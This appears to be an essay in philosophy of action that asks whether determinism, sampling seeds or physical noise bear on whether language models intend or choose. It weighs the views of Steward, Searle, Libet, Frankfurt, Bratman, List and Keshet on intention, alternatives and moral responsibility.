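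A compatibilist will answer that a person can settle a matter even if earlier events guaranteed that she would. Whether the washing gets wet depends on what the woman does, which depends on what she believes and wants. Earlier events may have guaranteed that she would bring it in, but they didn't guarantee that it would come in *regardless* of what she decided. Steward would say that this makes the woman a link in a chain, like a falling domino, which determines whether the next one falls without settling anything.

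A compatibilist can reply that dominoes aren't agents because they don't weigh up reasons. The disagreement is then about whether weighing up reasons is enough for agency, or whether something must also be open until the weighing is done. Even if Steward is right, her argument is directly about acting, not intending. People have intended to square the circle, which is impossible, so the impossibility of acting wouldn't show that nobody could form an intention.

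In *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle describes a *gap* between the reasons someone has and the decision she makes. The woman at the window may have equally good reasons to go outside and to stay in, and these reasons don't seem to her to force her decision. He finds further gaps between deciding to do something and starting to do it, and between starting a long task and carrying on with it. For example, someone who has decided to learn Russian still has to start studying and then keep studying.

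Searle's contrasting example is an addict whose craving is sufficient to make him take the drug. Searle thinks such cases are typical of irrational behaviour, and that rational decisions presuppose the gap. But the addict presumably still intends to take the drug, and knows what he is doing when he looks for it. On Searle's own account, then, closing the gap threatens rationality or freedom, but not the existence of intentions.

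The gap could also be only apparent. Our reasons may seem not to force a decision because we aren't aware of everything in our brains that leads to it. Searle recognised this possibility but thought it would be an odd result for evolution to produce, since our elaborate conscious deliberation would then make no difference. This objection isn't convincing, because deliberation could determine what people do even if it could only have ended one way, just as the steps of a calculation can determine its answer without leaving room for choice.

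### Why brain recordings don't test determinism

People sometimes cite experiments by the physiologist Benjamin Libet as evidence that the brain starts an action before the person consciously decides to act. In 1983, Libet and his colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it, and to note the position of a spot moving round a clock face when they first became aware of the urge. Electrodes on the scalp recorded a slow build-up of brain activity, the *readiness potential*, which began about half a second before the movement. People reported becoming aware of the urge only about a fifth of a second before the movement.

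These results are about when a conscious urge occurs, not whether anything is determined. Determinism is a claim about the *complete* state of the world and the laws of nature, and electrodes on the scalp measure very little of that state. The build-up might make a movement more likely without making it certain, or an undetermined event might have started the build-up. The urge could also have come before the build-up in a fully deterministic brain. Finally, the readiness potential is clear only when researchers average many trials, so it can't show that any single movement was inevitable.

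In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation of the build-up. In their model, brain activity drifts up and down at random, and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. When researchers align recordings by the moment of movement and average them, they see a gradual rise, because activity just before a crossing is usually already high. On this account, the start of the rise needn't be a decision. The randomness in the model doesn't support indeterminism either, since a coin toss also looks random and may be deterministic.

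Later brain-scanning studies predicted several seconds in advance which of two buttons people would press, but with only about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even perfect prediction would leave out the relevant intention, which Libet's volunteers had formed when they agreed to flex their wrists at some point, minutes before any electrode registered a build-up.

### Intending without alternatives

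The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be responsible for what he does even if he couldn't have done anything else. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to intervene if Jones seems about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Black's presence ensures that Jones will perform the action, but it has no effect on his decision.

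Opponents ask how Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes determinism, which they think rules out responsibility. If no sign guarantees it, Jones could still surprise Black, and so had an alternative. This is a serious objection to the claim about responsibility, but it matters less to the question of intention, because we don't have to ask whether Jones's brain is deterministic before we can understand the story as one in which he intended his action.

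Frankfurt's later account of action also does not depend on whether determinism is true. He thought a person acts when his movements are under his guidance. A driver coasting downhill may not touch the wheel for a while, but he is still driving if he is ready to correct the car's course. Such guidance requires the right connections between what the driver notices and what he does, and a deterministic system could have those connections.

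Michael Bratman, another American philosopher, gives the fullest account of what distinguishes an intention from a strong desire. Suppose the woman at the window decides at noon to bring in the washing at five. On his view, her intention has three typical effects:

- She doesn't reopen the question unless something relevant changes.
- She works out the means, such as finding the basket before five.
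- She rules out plans that conflict with it, such as being at the shops at five.

A desire to bring in the washing needn't have any of these effects, since she could also want to be at the shops at five. Bratman's account explains why intentions are useful to creatures that can't deliberate about everything at the last moment, and it doesn't mention an open future. Indeed, plans would be of little use if a person's decisions at noon had no reliable effect on what she did at five.

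Bratman's account also suggests what to look for in machines. A model that plans a rhyme before writing the line has a state that shapes the words leading up to the rhyme, which is a small-scale example of working out means to an end. The model would have more of what he describes if it kept to a plan over a long task, abandoned it when there was good reason to, and refused new goals that conflicted with it. None of this depends on whether the model is deterministic. A critic like Searle will reply that a state might have all these effects and still not be about anything, but that objection concerns content rather than determinism.

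### Alternatives at the level of agents

List agrees with Steward that free will requires alternatives, and he thinks agents can have them in a deterministic world. Dennett had used Martin Luther's supposed remark "Here I stand; I can do no other" as an example of a free act without alternatives. List thinks Luther did have an alternative. He could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

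To explain how such alternatives could exist, List distinguishes what is possible given an exact physical state from what is possible given a state described by beliefs and desires. Suppose that four exact brain states, *b*1 to *b*4, would each make it true that the woman sees the rain, wants dry washing and dislikes getting wet. Suppose also that the laws of physics lead from the first three to her going outside and from *b*4 to her staying in. If she is in *b*2, the laws allow only one outcome. But given only her beliefs and desires, she could go out or stay in. So the world can be deterministic at the level of physics and indeterministic at the level of agents.

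One objection is that this kind of possibility is too easy to have, since even a tossed coin has it. "The coin is in the air" covers many exact states, some of which lead to heads and others to tails, yet coins don't have choices. List can answer that the coin isn't an agent, so its alternatives aren't options for it. A harder objection is that the woman was in fact in *b*2, and from there she could only go outside. List would say that this objection moves to a level at which there are no agents or options. Anyone who shares Steward's intuition will think the matter was really settled at that level. The example at least shows that "she could have stayed in" can state a fact about the woman and not just express our ignorance of her brain.

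### A model that says "yes" seven times in ten

A user asks a language model whether to bring in the washing. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" a probability of 0.3. Something then has to pick a word, and engineers can do this in at least three ways:

| Method | How it picks the word | What happens if the user asks again |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelier token** | Takes "yes" because 0.7 is more than 0.3 | Always "yes" |
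| **Fixed seed** | A formula turns a starting number, the seed, into a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.82. Below 0.7 means "yes", and anything else means "no" | Always "no", if the program restarts with the same seed |
| **Physical noise** | The same rule, but the number comes from something like electrical noise in a circuit | "Yes" about 70 per cent of the time |

The first two methods are deterministic. The third may not be, if the noise comes from a quantum event with no sufficient cause. A user who doesn't know the seed can't tell a long run of seeded answers from a run of answers produced by noise. *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018) distinguishes between systems that are deterministic and predictable, deterministic but unpredictable, and not deterministic.

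None of these differences affects how the model arrived at 0.7 and 0.3. If the model has a state that is about rain, or anything like a preference for dry washing, that state influenced the probabilities before the number was drawn. The source of the number also doesn't affect how the model treats the chosen word afterwards. Once "no" is part of the text, the model may go on to explain that the shower will soon pass, and it will do so in the same way whether the 0.82 came from a formula or a circuit. So whether the model has intentions doesn't depend on whether it uses a fixed seed or physical noise.

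Whether the model samples could make a difference, but not one that favours indeterminism. When the draw produces "no", the model gives the answer that its own processing made less likely. Charles Taylor describes a similar case in *Responsibility for Self*, where he criticises the idea that we choose our values without any reasons. Someone torn between staying with his sick mother and going on holiday might just find himself doing one of the two. Taylor says that here "choice fades into non-choice", because choosing requires a person to feel the pull of the alternatives and assent to one. Always taking the likelier token is closer to acting on the stronger reason than sampling is.

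That comparison has limits, because the probabilities are for words and needn't measure the strength of reasons. If the model had given 0.5 each to "yes" and "certainly", the draw would have changed only how it phrased the same answer. People also use chance for unimportant choices, and someone who can't decide between two films may toss a coin. But she decides to use the coin and intends to follow it, whereas the engineers decided that the model would use a draw.

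The seed does matter if free will requires unpredictability. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* rejects *strong compatibilism*, the belief that Alice could have free will even if a machine predicted all her future choices and she could check its predictions afterwards. Anyone with a copy of the seeded model, its seed and its inputs could predict all its choices, so by that standard the model would lack free will. Replacing the seed with physical noise would prevent these predictions, but it wouldn't make the draws any more the model's own choices. List doesn't think free will requires unpredictability. He never orders alcohol in restaurants, and his friends can predict this because they know his reasons.

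### Sampling, commitment and free will

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, agrees that randomness doesn't amount to choice, and uses this in an argument about moral responsibility. It covers transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, and has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*, the kind that someone has when her actions express commitments she can answer for.
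2. Such agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Such agency is the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack both intrinsic intentionality and that capacity, and so lack free will of this kind.

He concludes that it isn't appropriate to hold these systems morally responsible, and that responsibility stays with the people who design, deploy and use them. A person can be blamed for deliberately deceiving a friend but not for hurting one during an epileptic seizure, because the movement expresses no commitment.

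Keshet's argument depends on the model's lack of intrinsic intentionality and ownership of its answers, not on whether the model is deterministic. He would still say that the model wasn't choosing if engineers replaced random sampling with physical noise or with a rule that always takes the more likely token. But if the model's states had intrinsic intentionality and it could regard its answers as its own, his fourth premise would be false, whether or not the model was deterministic.

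His appendix confirms this. A compatibilist might object that free will requires only that actions have the right causes, typically in a mechanism that responds to reasons. Keshet accepts that free will doesn't require indeterminism. He answers that transformers fail even this test, because they don't recognise reasons as reasons or endorse what they produce. One definition early in the paper fits this position less well, because it describes free will as a capacity to determine one's actions in a way that isn't reducible to "external causation alone". In a deterministic world, every action has sufficient causes that existed before the agent was born, so a reader could take the definition to require indeterminism. Keshet can avoid that reading by stressing "alone", since a person's own reasons are also among the causes of what she does. But a model's internal states are among the causes of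 its answers too, so he again needs the claim that those states mean nothing to the model.

Keshet supports that claim with mostly familiar arguments. He cites Searle on syntax and Harnad on symbol grounding, and adds that models with cameras or microphones still rely too heavily on text. He also contrasts responding to reasons with following statistical correlations. But suppose the user adds that the washing is already indoors, and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.7 to 0.02. The model has then responded to a consideration that counts against going outside. Its use of statistics doesn't show otherwise, just as an account of a person's neurons doesn't show that the person ignores reasons. Keshet would say that the model hasn't recognised the new fact *as* a reason. He may be right, but that is a claim about what the model's states mean to it, and describing how the model calculates probabilities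 doesn't establish it.

He also says that sampling plays no part in training, so models learn without generating their own text or correcting themselves. This is true when a model is learning to predict existing text. Many current models then go through reinforcement learning, in which they generate answers and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This weakens an argument that relies on models never having learned from the results of what they do, though it doesn't give them commitments.

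His best evidence is that a model's output can be inconsistent. A model may generate a claim that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, with no means of reconciling the two. On Bratman's account, too, something that never sticks to a plan has no intentions. But this evidence is about the stability of a particular system, and a system with lasting memory might be more consistent.

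List is more favourable to the idea of free will in machines because he sets weaker conditions for it. In his view, anything has free will if it is an *intentional agent*, which acts on beliefs and desires; has *alternative possibilities*; and has *causal control*, meaning that its intentional states make the difference to what it does. He doesn't require consciousness, and he treats moral responsibility as a separate matter that also requires moral understanding, so an ape could have free will on his account without being to blame for anything. He also argues that people are made of cells that are mindless mechanisms, so if we have free will, an AI system's mechanical make-up can't by itself show that it has none.

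Deterministic algorithms aren't an obstacle either, because the alternatives that matter to him are at the level of agents. He notes that almost 60 per cent of philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, though many of them would not define alternatives as he does, or require them. He decides whether a system meets the three conditions by asking whether they are part of the best explanation of what it does. A chess computer fails because we can explain its behaviour just as well by treating it as a device that maps each position to a move. A person could be deterministic and still meet the conditions, so determinism isn't why the chess computer fails.

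The philosopher Frank Martela, also in 2025, applies similar conditions to existing systems and concludes that agents built on language models already have what he calls *functional* free will. List doesn't commit himself to that conclusion. He also avoids Martela's distinction between functional and physical free will, because it suggests that the functional kind is inferior. List thinks free will exists only at the level of agents, so there is no physical kind that could be better.

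Keshet and List therefore agree that free will is compatible with determinism and doesn't come from randomness. They disagree about what we can infer from the usefulness of explaining a system by its beliefs and goals. Keshet thinks such explanations only help us predict behaviour, and give no evidence about whether anything has meaning for the system. List treats their success as *evidence* of real beliefs and goals, just as the success of explanations in physics is evidence that gravity is real. This is more cautious than Dennett's view, because List allows that a useful explanation could turn out to be mistaken.

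A difficulty with List's test is that its result depends on who is doing the explaining. He suggests that we could attribute free will to an AI system so complex that explaining it without mentioning goals would be practically infeasible. If researchers found a simple account of how a model's circuits produce its answers, the case for its free will would weaken, even though the model hadn't changed. List can reply that only our evidence would have changed, but he would then need to say what fact the evidence was about, and why a complete account of a person's neurons wouldn't weaken the case for that person's free will.
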